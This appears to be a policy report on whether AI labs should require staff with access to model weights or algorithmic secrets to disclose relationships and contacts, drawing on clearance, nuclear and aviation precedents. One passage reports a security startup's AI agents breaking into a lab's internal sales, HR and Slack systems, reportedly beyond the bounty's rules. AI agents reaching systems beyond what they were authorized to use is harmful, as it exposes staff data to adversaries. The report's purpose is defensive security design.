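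The Air Force also had trouble keeping the programme simple. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Healthy Crew*, General Garrett Harencak called it "overly bureaucratic" and complained that people had added layers of oversight to pass inspections. The 2015 manual lets units set their own procedures but forbids them to add requirements. A lab could reasonably adopt the same ban, since its insider-risk team will also be tempted to add requirements when nobody blames it for asking too many questions.

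### What a private lab would have to replace

Government officials classify information as Secret or Top Secret, and those labels determine who needs a clearance and therefore who must disclose relationships. AI labs have no such legal system. Trade-secret law can punish theft, but it doesn't establish whether a particular training technique is sensitive enough that a researcher must report a friend's question about it. A lab has to write and maintain its own labels before it can divide reporting duties by access.

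Directive 3's definition of a foreign national, which covers anyone who isn't a US citizen or national, would also need work. Most people with clearances are citizens, so the definition covers a limited number of their friends. At an AI lab, the same rule might require an American researcher to report a close friendship with a foreign colleague, and a researcher from Chengdu to report nearly everyone they grew up with. Excluding colleagues would remove some of these reports. Sandia's exclusion for family members would remove more, though a lab worried about pressure on relatives would want something like Sandia's rule on relatives who move.

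A better rule for a lab would require staff to report specific ties that could create a conflict of interest or allow coercion, such as a partner of any nationality who works for a foreign government or a rival developer. This would depart from the government's model, but it would produce fewer useless reports and cover ties to domestic rivals, which Directive 3's rule on foreign contacts doesn't.

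Government agencies can also do more with a report than a lab can. Directive 3 requires them to analyse what people disclose and to share anything worrying with counterintelligence or law enforcement officials where appropriate. They may be able to check a friend's name against classified records. A lab's insider-risk team, even one with former intelligence officers, usually can't, so it may learn that a friend works for a small consultancy but not who owns it. The June 2026 memorandum encourages partnerships between AI companies and government agencies, which could help. Without them, a lab will learn less from each disclosure than an agency would, which is another reason to ask for fewer disclosures.

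Penalties also differ. Someone who breaks Directive 3 can lose their clearance, and with it the ability to do classified work for any employer, while a researcher fired by an AI lab might have an offer from a competitor within a week. This makes a lab's rules easier to ignore, but lighter penalties can also help, since Takáts's model of bank reports suggests that very heavy ones lead people to report everything. Even without heavy penalties, people may hide things to keep access they value. Contractors don't have to impose the harshest penalty first, because section 117.8 requires them to have a graduated scale of discipline for employees' security violations.

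Labs can copy the fairer parts of the nuclear programme without any new law. They can give written reasons for removing someone's access, have a more senior person review the decision, and allow temporary suspension without treating the employee as a suspect. The drawbacks of the stricter parts may outweigh their benefits, especially at small companies. RAND studied seven US security compliance systems, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and warned that overly strict requirements for AI labs could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms.

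Governments have long used these rules, but that is only weak evidence that the rules work. Governments had to protect classified information somehow, and they may have kept a rule because removing it felt risky. Directive 3 requires the government to monitor how effective its reporting requirements are, and the nuclear programme produces annual figures on how many people it removes and why. But a rise in removals could mean that officials had become either better at finding problems or stricter.

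*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 contractors were urging DCSA to provide more data on continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks to look for problems between full investigations. DCSA was gathering more information on how it manages and resolves the alerts from these checks.

An AI lab could test its own split duty with two counts. The first is how often a report from someone without sensitive access led the insider-risk team to warn someone who had it. If that almost never happened after a few years of good training, it would be hard to justify applying the suspicious-contact duty to the whole workforce. The second is how often a disclosed relationship changed a decision about someone's access or led to useful advice. If nearly all disclosures did neither, the lab should ask about fewer kinds of relationships.

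## Deciding who counts as having access

To limit a reporting duty to staff with sensitive access, a lab needs a list of those staff. This list is much easier to draw up for model weights than for algorithmic secrets.

### Why weights are easier

To list who has access to weights, a lab can start with the permissions on the few servers that store them. RAND's SL2 benchmark keeps weights off laptops and other local devices, so a lab at that level shouldn't have stray copies to track down. The list also needs to include administrators who can change the permissions, since they could give themselves access. The security team can check all of this in the account records.

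A lab has no complete record of who knows its algorithmic secrets. It can look up who opened a document that describes a training recipe, but not who heard about the recipe in conversation.

The length of the list depends a lot on what the secret is for. A small team can keep some techniques to itself, but many are useless until engineers and IT staff implement them, and the lab then has to count those people too. Outsiders can also work out some secrets from how a product behaves. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, was easy to notice once people could use one, so a list of employees who knew it would soon have been pointless.

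Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how complicated it is. It would help if the most valuable secrets were also the most complicated, because few people could then pass them on.

The lists for weights and secrets will overlap, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Anyone who can study a model's weights closely probably also belongs on the list for some algorithmic secrets.

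### How RAND's compartments produce a list

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through a fictional lab to show how compartments work. The lab's training team has a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Dr Chen, who works on data curation, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data, so her team can decide which data to prioritise.

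With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the lab is better protected against outsiders, but any employee who logs in can still open the recipe. An accurate access list at this lab would include every employee, so a duty limited to people with access would cover the whole workforce.

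At ISL2, Chen has to ask her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends her a summary. The ISL2 benchmark mentions "compartmented authorization lists", but the fuller description relies on managers' discipline and the lab's culture rather than any formal structure. A lab could attach a disclosure duty to such a list, but the duty would not cover anyone a helpful colleague had told informally.

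ISL3 is the first level with an access list good enough to determine who has a reporting duty. The lab documents each compartment, gives it a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, and uses its login system to keep out anyone who isn't on the authorisation list. In the example, the training compartment becomes ALPINE and the data compartment becomes SUMMIT. Members sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment, which is a good time to explain a reporting duty. Chen never sees an ALPINE document. Someone in ALPINE writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel. This triggers an alert because nobody has made such a transfer before.

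Chen probably doesn't belong on ALPINE's list after one summary, but after ten she might be able to reconstruct a good part of the recipe. The log of transfers lets the security team notice this and start treating her as a member.

At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys. Two people in ALPINE must approve Chen's request, her copy carries a unique marker, and software tracks any document she makes from it. Someone with full control of every SUMMIT server would still learn nothing about ALPINE from them. Encryption can also shorten the list of people with access, because it no longer has to include administrators who can't decrypt a compartment's files. RAND's framework adds relationship reporting at this level, when a lab should already know fairly precisely whom to ask.

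ISL5 confines staff in the most sensitive compartments to one compartment each, in physically separate facilities. Moving to another compartment requires a formal review and may involve a cooling-off period. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, so she sends her request through administrators who can see its routing but not its technical content. These administrators may know no algorithmic secrets, but they could tell a spy whom to approach, so they should have the same disclosure duty as the researchers.

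A real lab would have messier teams than the ones in this illustrative story. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed strongly that protecting algorithmic secrets requires compartments, but they disagreed about whether measures that slow research are worthwhile. Researchers also often need to combine ideas from several areas. A lab that decides strict compartments would hinder its research too much will have a longer and less reliable list of people who should disclose relationships.

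### Tracing who can reach a secret

The first step in listing the staff with access is to name the assets. A name like "the ALPINE training recipe" is specific enough that the lab can assign an owner to decide who needs to know it, whereas nobody can say who has access to "our research". RAND leaves each lab to choose which of its secrets are sensitive, so the length of the list depends partly on how many the lab chooses.

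The lab then has to identify each way of reaching the asset. Some people open it as part of their work. Others administer the storage, the backups or the login system, and could open it. A third group learns about it from meetings or slides.

Internal AI tools are a newer and easily overlooked route to access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a lab's code might show employees material from compartments they aren't allowed to enter. Security staff at leading AI companies told them this is a growing concern. A model trained on internal documents poses a similar problem, since anyone who can question it may be able to extract what it has learned.

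Suppose 40 researchers work with a secret, 12 administrators run the systems that hold it, and 15 managers and assistants hear about it in reviews. If nobody is in two groups, the list has 67 people. If each person makes ten disclosures a year and each disclosure takes half an hour to review, as in the earlier example, reviewing their relationships takes 335 hours a year. Now suppose 1,500 engineers, including all the researchers and administrators, use a coding assistant that can search the code containing the secret. The list grows to 1,515 people and the work to 7,575 hours a year. Restricting what the assistant can search would be far better than asking another 1,448 people about their relationships.

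After tracing access, the lab should attach the duty to the authorisation list, so that adding a name automatically starts the process. A separate spreadsheet in the human resources department would soon be out of date. The list should also include people who are entitled to request access but don't currently have it. At ISL3, administrators get special privileges only when they need them for a task, so a snapshot taken when no repairs are under way could leave out everyone who repairs the servers. Because managers may have reasons to keep the list short, someone outside the team should compare it with the access logs from time to time.

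### Support staff who can read too much

Edward Snowden worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) through outside contractors, partly as a systems administrator, before he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents in 2013. A 2016 review by the House intelligence committee concluded that he had used his administrator access to search colleagues' personal drives. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said after the leak that the agency planned to cut its system administrators by about 90 per cent. A lab should likewise remove access that people don't need before deciding what to ask of those who still have it.

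Jack Teixeira had a more junior job. He was an IT specialist in an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, and the access he needed to maintain a top-secret network also let him read the intelligence on it. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the FBI believes he began posting classified information on Discord, an online chat platform, as early as February 2022. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

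The Air Force Inspector General found that many people in the wing had confused access with need to know. They thought that anyone with a clearance and a login could look at whatever they found. The rules were partly to blame, because most of them put the responsibility on the person who hands information over, which makes little sense on a network where users can look things up themselves. The unit had also encouraged its IT specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered. The briefings contained more classified detail than the specialists needed, and made it harder for colleagues to question why an IT worker was reading intelligence.

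Teixeira also worked night shifts on a three-person crew that mainly checked the heating and air conditioning and answered the phones, and nobody monitored what they printed.

A lab should base its reporting duties on who can access its model weights or algorithmic secrets, rather than on who needs them for work. Teixeira could read intelligence he didn't need for his job, so a list based on need would have left him out. The lab can then use the names of people who have access they don't need as a guide to whose access it should cut.

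Putting Teixeira on a list wouldn't have been enough, though. He had a top-secret clearance, so the government's disclosure rules already applied to him. Colleagues noticed worrying behaviour four times. In September 2022 one saw him copying information onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked that he had.

Supervisors twice ordered him to stop looking into intelligence he didn't need, and in January 2023 a colleague caught him doing it again. Three people who understood their duty to report deliberately withheld the full details from security officials. The Air Force Inspector General thinks a proper report from any of them could have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023).

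Both cases are good evidence about how much support staff can access, but not about contact reporting. Prosecutors didn't accuse either man of working for a foreign intelligence service, and it's hard to see what foreign contact a better reporting form would have uncovered.

### When the duty starts and ends

A lab should ask about relationships before it grants access, while it still has time to discuss a problem calmly. If it asks afterwards, the only remedy may be to take the researcher off a project they've already learned about. When work can't wait, the newcomer can start with the kind of summary Dr Chen received. When a lab puts an existing project into a compartment, the team already has access, so the lab should give them notice and let people move elsewhere.

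When the duty should end depends on what the person had access to. Someone who loses access to the weights can't reproduce them from memory, so their duty could end after perhaps three months. Keeping the duty for that short period is still worthwhile because they know how the lab guards the weights and who else can copy them, and an approach that began earlier may become obvious only after their access ends.

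A researcher who leaves the ALPINE compartment still knows its secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some techniques give an advantage for only weeks, while others stay valuable for years, so a single fixed period for continued reporting would be too long for some secrets and too short for others. The owner of each secret could set a period, such as a year, and end the duty early if the lab publishes the method or a rival discovers it. This works best for people who change teams, since a lab has much less power over those who resign.

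### Eight jobs

The table applies these steps to eight roles at a lab with a split duty, where staff on the list must disclose relationships.

| Role | What the person can reach | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Unpublished training methods | Yes |
| Cluster administrator, who runs the computers used for training | Files on the machines, and often the permissions | Yes, unless encryption keeps them out |
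| Interpretability researcher, who studies how models work inside | Often the weights themselves | Usually |
| Inference engineer, who makes finished models run faster | Weights and unpublished methods | Yes |
| Executive assistant | Possibly an executive's email, slides and meetings | If they can open the mailbox |
| Recruiter | Names, teams and hiring plans | Usually not |
| Outside evaluator, who tests models for another organisation | Usually only a model's answers | Usually not |
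| Contractor | Anything from the car park to the weights | Depends on their access |

A lab's cluster administrator is in a position similar to Snowden's or Teixeira's. They may have no interest in training methods, but they can probably read the files that contain them. A lab could take the administrator off the list by encrypting those files with keys somebody else holds, but it would have to test that this works, including for backups and emergency repairs.

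Whether interpretability researchers count as having access depends more on their tools than their job title. Those who run their own code on the weights belong on the list, but those who study only publicly downloadable models don't, unless they also know the lab's secrets. It's harder to decide about a researcher who uses an internal tool that returns small, limited outputs. They couldn't copy the model quickly, but the outputs might reveal how the lab built it, so it's safer to include the researcher until the security team has checked.

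An executive assistant who only books travel can stay off the list. An assistant who can open the chief scientist's mailbox should be on it, because they have much the same access to documents as the chief scientist. They may not understand the research, but a spy could still ask them to forward an attachment.

The recruiter is a harder case. The fact that Dr Chen's colleague works on pretraining helps a spy find a target, but it isn't an algorithmic secret. If the lab listed everyone who knows such things, the list would include most of the office. A recruiter who hires for a secret project is an exception.

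An outside evaluator who receives weights or internal documents has sensitive access, but if they had to tell the lab about their relationships, the lab would hold private information about someone who may be about to publish something unflattering about its model. It would be better for the evaluator's own employer to collect the disclosures and confirm to the lab that it has reviewed them. The lab could still ask the evaluator to report suspicious approaches.

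The term "contractor" describes how the lab pays someone and gives almost no information about what they can access. Edward Snowden was a contractor when he copied classified NSA documents. A contracted engineer who maintains the training cluster should have the same reporting duties as an employee who does that work, but a contracted gardener doesn't need them.

### What labs have said about access

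OpenAI has restricted access to its internal projects, according to Financial Times reporting from July 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", which limits employees to the projects they are cleared for. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces. OpenAI also tightened its vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

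Some staff found the tents almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI has since refined the approach. An all-or-nothing tent makes it easy to list who has access, but the list will include people who needed only one small part of the project. Requiring everyone on it to disclose relationships would cover more people than necessary.

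The restrictions also came fairly late. Some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the company's security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). A lab that starts restricting information years into its research has to work out which employees already know which secrets.

Anthropic's published commitments have focused mainly on weights. The stricter protections it introduced in May 2025 included two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The security standard behind those measures did not cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company, for example by compromising an insider. Contact reporting is most useful against that threat. Anthropic has since revised its policy.

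The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. It focuses mainly on preventing weight theft. A lab's commitment to one of RAND's levels also doesn't show which employees the lab has put in its stricter insider-threat tier.

Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, commit to background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased model parameters, or who might reasonably gain that ability. The checks also cover people with access to the systems that control who gets in. This is a good definition for a lab to borrow because it would include a cluster administrator who had never opened the weights.

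The Code's definition is too narrow for algorithmic secrets, because a pretraining researcher could know a valuable method without being able to read the parameters of any unreleased model. A background check also won't reveal a relationship that begins after the check, so a lab that wants to know about new ties would have to add its own disclosure duty.

### What ordinary business systems reveal

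In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, announced that it had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Its researchers were taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find security flaws. *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents exploited weaknesses in business software from other companies. Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

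Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they hadn't accessed weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cybersecurity lead, Logan Graham, said the hack had actually taken "several days" and fell outside the programme's rules. Both timings may be right, because Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

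According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report at the newspaper's invitation, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

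Even by Anthropic's account, the systems that Cathedral reached would be useful to a spy looking for recruits. Salaries and job offers suggest which employees a lab values most, and perhaps which ones feel underpaid. Meeting transcripts show who works with whom. A lab's payroll software can reveal who wrote a training recipe even if the recipe itself is well guarded. Some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网, although neither company has said that they contained algorithmic secrets.

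A lab should therefore keep relationship disclosures out of its ordinary human resources system, where an intruder could match an employee's salary with their debts and foreign relatives. The access list should include the staff who administer the disclosures and any outside testers who might come across them. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Cathedral's researchers would test its defences too, and a tester who succeeds may read the files the lab most wants to hide.

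### Keeping the list secret

An adversary who obtained the list of people with access would know whom to target. Suppose a lab has 4,000 staff, 100 of whom have sensitive access. A spy who chose employees at random would have to approach about 200 to reach five with access. If people with access report 60 per cent of approaches and everyone else reports 20 per cent, as in the earlier example, the insider-risk team would receive about 42 reports. A spy with the list could approach only five people, all with access, and the team would receive about three reports.

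Spies can use research papers and professional networking profiles to choose their targets, so their choices aren't random. A lab can't hide that a well-known researcher works on pretraining, but it has a better chance of hiding which compartments that researcher can enter and which lesser-known administrators and assistants have the same access.

Keeping the list of people with access secret makes everyday work harder. Under OpenAI's rule, employees had to know which colleagues they could talk to about Strawberry. A lab could let members of a compartment check one name at a time, record each search, and prevent anyone from downloading the whole list. It should also avoid revealing the list through calendar invitations to a disclosure briefing or an email that shows every recipient's name.

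A duty covering the whole workforce has a small advantage, because filling in a disclosure form wouldn't identify someone as having access. But the lab would still need authorisation lists to run its compartments, so it would have to protect much the same list, along with private information about thousands more people.

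## Whether access encourages reporting or concealment

Even with an accurate access list, a lab relies on the people on it to report honestly. Suppose the pretraining researcher took the $300 consulting call, talked about industry trends for an hour, and realised the next day that two of the questions had come close to the team's unpublished work. The researcher gave nothing away, but the call is embarrassing, and reporting it might mean losing the project. Valuing their access gives the researcher stronger reasons both to report the call and to hide it, because they have more to lose either way.

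### Reporting as the price of access

Access to a leading lab's best methods brings interesting work and good career prospects, so the lab can reasonably ask staff to report contacts in return. People who accept a reporting duty when they join a compartment may also take it more seriously than they would a rule emailed to all staff.

Control over access also gives the lab a penalty it might be willing to use. Few managers would dismiss a recruiter for not mentioning a friendship, and the recruiter can probably guess that. Taking a researcher off one project is much milder than dismissal, since the researcher keeps their job and salary and the lab can restore access later.

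Regular contact with the insider-risk team may also encourage reporting, because people find it easier to confide in somebody they already know. For example, many US flight surgeons, the doctors who assess whether military pilots are fit to fly, wear flight suits and fly a certain number of hours a year. They do this partly so that pilots will trust them enough to tell them about health problems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Lie to Fly’ Is Part of Pilot Culture*.

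### Why an honest report is risky

The insider-risk team has good reason to be cautious with the researcher's story. It will be widely criticized if it leaves the researcher in place and the consultancy turns out to be a front, but hardly anyone outside the project will hear about it if the team removes an innocent researcher. The researcher can foresee this, and may also doubt that anybody would ever discover an hour's phone call. Saying nothing is therefore tempting, especially for a researcher who loves the project.

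A simple model shows which effect wins. It describes a loyal employee with an awkward but innocent contact, not a deliberate spy. It has five quantities:

- V is the value of access to the employee.
- h is the trouble of reporting, including the embarrassment.
- q is the chance that an honest report costs the employee their access.
- d is the chance that the lab discovers a concealed contact.
- S is the further penalty for concealment, on top of losing access.

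Reporting costs the employee h + qV on average. Concealment costs d × (V + S), because an employee whom the lab catches always loses access. Reporting therefore pays when

d > (h + qV) / (V + S)

A lab wants the threshold on the right-hand side to be low, so that people report even when they probably wouldn't get caught. The table uses h = 2 and S = 50.

| Chance that honesty costs access (q) | Threshold without access (V = 0) | Threshold at V = 100 | Threshold at V = 1,000 |
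|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

If an honest report leads to loss of access only one time in a hundred, having access halves the threshold chance of detection above which an employee will report, from 0.04 to 0.02. If it does so three times in ten, having access raises the threshold to about 0.21.

The threshold is an average of h/S, the threshold for someone without access, and q, weighted by S and V respectively. As access becomes more valuable, the threshold moves from h/S towards q, so it falls only when q is below h/S, which is 0.04 in this example. When V is very large, the threshold is almost equal to q, so someone who cares about little except the project will report only if they think the lab is more likely to discover a hidden contact than to punish an honest report.

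The comparison with people who lack access depends heavily on S. The table assumes that a lab would punish a recruiter for concealment as harshly as a researcher, apart from the loss of access. If the recruiter would get only a mild reprimand, with S = 10, the recruiter's threshold rises to 0.2. A researcher still facing S = 50 would then be more willing to report than the recruiter as long as q was below 0.28. This considerably strengthens the argument that access is an incentive to report, because labs are probably reluctant to punish ordinary staff over their friendships.

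The chance q also varies with the contact. A researcher who ignored a strange message has done nothing wrong, so q is close to zero and the wish to keep access should encourage a report. A fiancé who works for a rival developer creates a conflict of interest, and a researcher could easily lose a project over it. Tying the duties to access will therefore probably work better for suspicious approaches than for the relationships a lab most needs to know about.

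People who have already concealed something have more reason to keep concealing it. If the researcher hides the consulting call for six months, the lab will find a late report harder to believe. If q rises to 0.5, the threshold is about 0.35, so a person who was only embarrassed at first now has a strong reason to stay quiet. A heavier penalty for concealment doesn't encourage reporting if the researcher expects to face it even after coming forward.

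The model leaves out conscience. Many employees would report because they want to protect the lab, and for them h may be close to zero or even negative. The model also depends on what employees believe about q and d, and those beliefs may be based on little more than a story about someone who told the truth and was taken off a project.

### Pilots who avoid doctors

Commercial and military pilots need medical approval to fly, and they can lose it if they report a health problem. Hoffman, Aden and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*, analysed responses from 264 military pilots to an internet survey that ran from November 2019 to August 2021. They found that 72 per cent had avoided health care in some way out of fear for their flying status. About 42 per cent had withheld information on medical screening, and 34 per cent had flown with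 a new symptom they thought a doctor should look at. More than half had sought informal medical care.

Air & Space Forces Magazine compares these pilots with more than 4,000 civilians in the same study. Among civilians who flew for pay, 66 per cent engaged in at least one kind of avoidance, compared with 44 per cent of those who didn't. This fits the model if q is high, since people hide more when their career is at stake than when only a hobby is. The military pilots also hid a lot even though their flight surgeons fly with them, so familiarity alone doesn't solve the problem.

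Pilots volunteered for the survey through social media advertisements and Air Force clinics, according to Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study* (2023), so those with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. Nobody could verify the anonymous replies. Military pilots also differ from hobbyists in age and medical system, so the value of flying may not explain the whole gap.

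*Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a better-defined group, the members of the country's main pilots' union. All members were emailed an anonymous questionnaire in autumn 2022, and the study analysed 1,220 replies, from perhaps a fifth of them. Of all 1,220 respondents, 28 per cent did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, and another 20 per cent left the question blank.

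Pilots with anxiety were more likely than the average pilot to conceal symptoms. Of the pilots who answered the question, about 27 per cent of those with no anxiety symptoms on a standard scale concealed or would conceal symptoms, compared with 68 per cent of those whose scores indicated an anxiety disorder. The pilots examiners most needed to hear from were therefore the least likely to report their symptoms. Fear of disclosure might itself make pilots anxious, which could account for part of the difference.

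*Fact Checking Medical Myths in Aviation*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, puts final denials at about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of pilot applicants who disclose a health issue and complete the process. With q that low, the model predicts a lot of honesty. But the FAA initially defers about 20 per cent of applicants with mental health diagnoses, who can't fly until their cases are resolved. The pilots' association AOPA points out that a review may take many months, during which the pilot is usually out of work, so the low rate of final denials "provides little solace". The FAA's rate also excludes applicants who gave up partway through.

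Adding a temporary loss to the model helps explain the pilots' behaviour. Suppose an honest report has a 0.2 per cent chance of ending access for good and a 20 per cent chance of causing a pause, which loses the employee 25, a quarter of the value of access. The average loss from reporting is then 2 + 0.2 + 5 = 7.2, and the threshold is about 0.05. Without the pause it would be about 0.015. A lab could therefore truthfully promise that honest people almost never lose access permanently, yet still deter them from reporting with long reviews.

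Pilots probably have more reason to hide health problems than researchers have to hide contacts. A serious illness can make a pilot unsafe, and a grounded pilot may lose their income, whereas an innocent contact doesn't make a researcher dangerous. Symptoms may also be easier to hide because they may leave no trace, while a consulting call leaves messages, a payment and another person who knows about it. The surveys are therefore better evidence that people can hide things to keep access they value than of how many researchers would do so.

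A contact form can't detect concealment by people who avoid learning what they would have to report. A pilot who never sees a doctor has no diagnosis to disclose. Similarly, an employee could avoid asking a new friend where they work, and so have nothing to report.

### Clearance holders and mental health treatment

People with US security clearances have also worried that they would lose their access if they were honest about their mental health. Figures from DCSA (2024) suggest that this rarely happens. Of 7,707,459 decisions on eligibility between 2012 and 2023, 142,336 involved a psychological concern. Officials denied or revoked eligibility for 1,165 people who had a psychological concern and at least one other concern. Another 178 people received formal notices on psychological grounds alone. No one in these cases lost eligibility solely for seeking care.

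For someone deciding whether to disclose a psychological problem, the risk is a little under 1 per cent, based on the 142,336 decisions that involved mental health. The risk from disclosing may be lower, because other problems, such as drug use, could have decided many of the 1,165 cases. DCSA's comparison makes the risk look much smaller because it uses all 7.7 million decisions, most of which had nothing to do with mental health. The figures don't include people who lost access only while officials investigated.

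At q = 0.01, the model implies that valuing access encourages honesty. Yet DCSA says a major reason cleared people don't seek care is that they fear for their clearances. Either they greatly overestimate the risk or they worry about things the figures don't include, such as delay and gossip.

The evidence about people who haven't yet applied is more encouraging. FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process* describes a study by the defence contractor Leidos, based on 16 interviews with current and former clearance holders and a survey of 300 prospective hires. A large majority of the prospective hires said they were willing to disclose their mental health history, and 80 per cent thought that seeking help should count in an applicant's favour. But it's easier to say this in a survey than to disclose that history when a job is at stake.

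The clearance system resembles contact reporting at a lab more closely than aviation does, because the same kind of official judges both foreign contacts and health. The lab's task is harder, though, because it can praise the researcher for reporting the consulting call but can hardly praise the call itself. DCSA can praise people for getting treatment, since treatment usually reduces the risk.

### What the nuclear forces found in 2014

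The US military's reliability programme for nuclear weapons staff also ties access to disclosure. Independent reviewers for the Department of Defense (2014) visited six Navy and seven Air Force nuclear sites, listened to staff of all ranks, and concluded that the programme was "enormously wasteful, harmful" and failed to achieve its purpose.

The reviewers found that units suspended people from nuclear duties over a sprained ankle, a broken finger or an eye appointment. Many suspended anyone who saw a doctor or dentist off the base, which no department-wide rule required. People were also suspended for the length of the routine clearance review every five years, even if nobody had a reason to doubt them. Some especially conscientious staff responded by going without medical care they needed, because they didn't want to let down their teams.

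Other people used the same rules to escape unpleasant work by declaring themselves "stressed", which got them suspended and relieved of guard or alert duty. Staff called this "playing the card". In the model, V is negative for these people, so losing access is a reward and they have a reason to report too much. Most AI researchers want to keep their access, but someone worn out from guarding the weights might not. A lab can avoid the problem by letting people leave sensitive work without giving a security reason.

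The department had already removed most of the unnecessary requirements from its own directive, but the reviewers found no commander who had stopped applying them. The commanders had some reason for this, because inspectors read hundreds of personnel and medical records, and a unit could fail over a single mistake.

The military changed the rules soon afterwards. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a follow-up by GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that a new manual in January 2015 dropped a procedure for temporarily removing people as soon as anything appeared to be wrong. In early 2016 the Air Force re-examined 3,167 security staff whom it had removed from the programme or rejected, and found that 2,628, or 83 per cent, could qualify. Some had since recovered from injuries or illnesses, so the earlier decisions weren't necessarily wrong, but the result suggests that many of the problems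 were temporary.

Inspectors also began to rely more on discussion and less on records. Officials at one nuclear wing told GAO that people now felt more comfortable disclosing problems and mistakes. A lab would hope for the same result, but this is an impression from one wing and concerns inspections more than private life.

Of the three examples, the nuclear programme is most like a lab's compartment, because it covers a limited group with a specific kind of access. The evidence comes from interviews, so it can't show how many people hid things. Military staff also can't resign as easily as researchers.

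### Making honesty less costly

Most of what a lab can do is lower q, or at least employees' estimates of it. In the French survey, 54 per cent of pilots said they would report their symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their careers, 15 per cent said they would not, and the rest didn't answer. A lab can't guarantee that a report will never affect access, but it can make a bad outcome rarer and less painful.

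The US government gives people credit for disclosure under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which sets out how officials decide who may hold a security clearance. It took effect in June 2017, and the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals still applied it in 2025. Foreign ties can count against someone, but promptly reporting foreign contacts counts in their favour. Concealment also counts against people, but less if they make a prompt, honest effort to correct it before anyone confronts them. Just Security recommends that labs adapt the directive for their most sensitive roles.

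The credit for correcting a concealment is the part most worth copying, because it lets people recover from a bad first decision. If a lab's promise of leniency cut the researcher's q for a late report from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold would fall from about 0.35 to 0.08. Prompt reports should still get better treatment than late ones, or people would have little reason to hurry.

A lab's promise that "nobody loses access for reporting" might be true even if people often lose access because of what they report, and an employee won't care much about the difference. A better promise would name common situations in which a report won't normally affect access, such as an unsolicited job offer or a friend at a foreign university.

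Separating advice from access decisions would also help. The researcher may want to ask whether the consulting call is serious before giving a name to the people who can end the project. In a 2019 study of 843 adults, mentioned in Air & Space Forces Magazine, participants were significantly less willing to disclose health risks when they thought an employer or insurer might learn of them than when only health researchers would. The FAA promotes peer support programmes for pilots, partly because of the stigma around seeking treatment.

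A lab could pay an outside adviser to take confidential questions and explain what usually happens after a report. But if the adviser keeps a warning confidential, the lab can't use it to protect anyone else. The adviser would need clear rules on when to alert the lab, for instance if someone has threatened an employee, and would have to explain those rules to employees before they share anything.

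When the insider-risk team needs time to investigate, the lab can move the researcher to other work on full pay. *Determining the Causes of Mental Health Issues in Airline Pilots*, a 2026 survey of 277 participants, similarly treats protection from job loss as a prerequisite for mental illness screening. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent chance of a pause, counted as a loss of 25, added 5 to the expected loss from reporting. If interesting work and full pay reduced the loss from a pause to 5, it would add only 1, and the threshold would fall from about 0.05 to 0.02.

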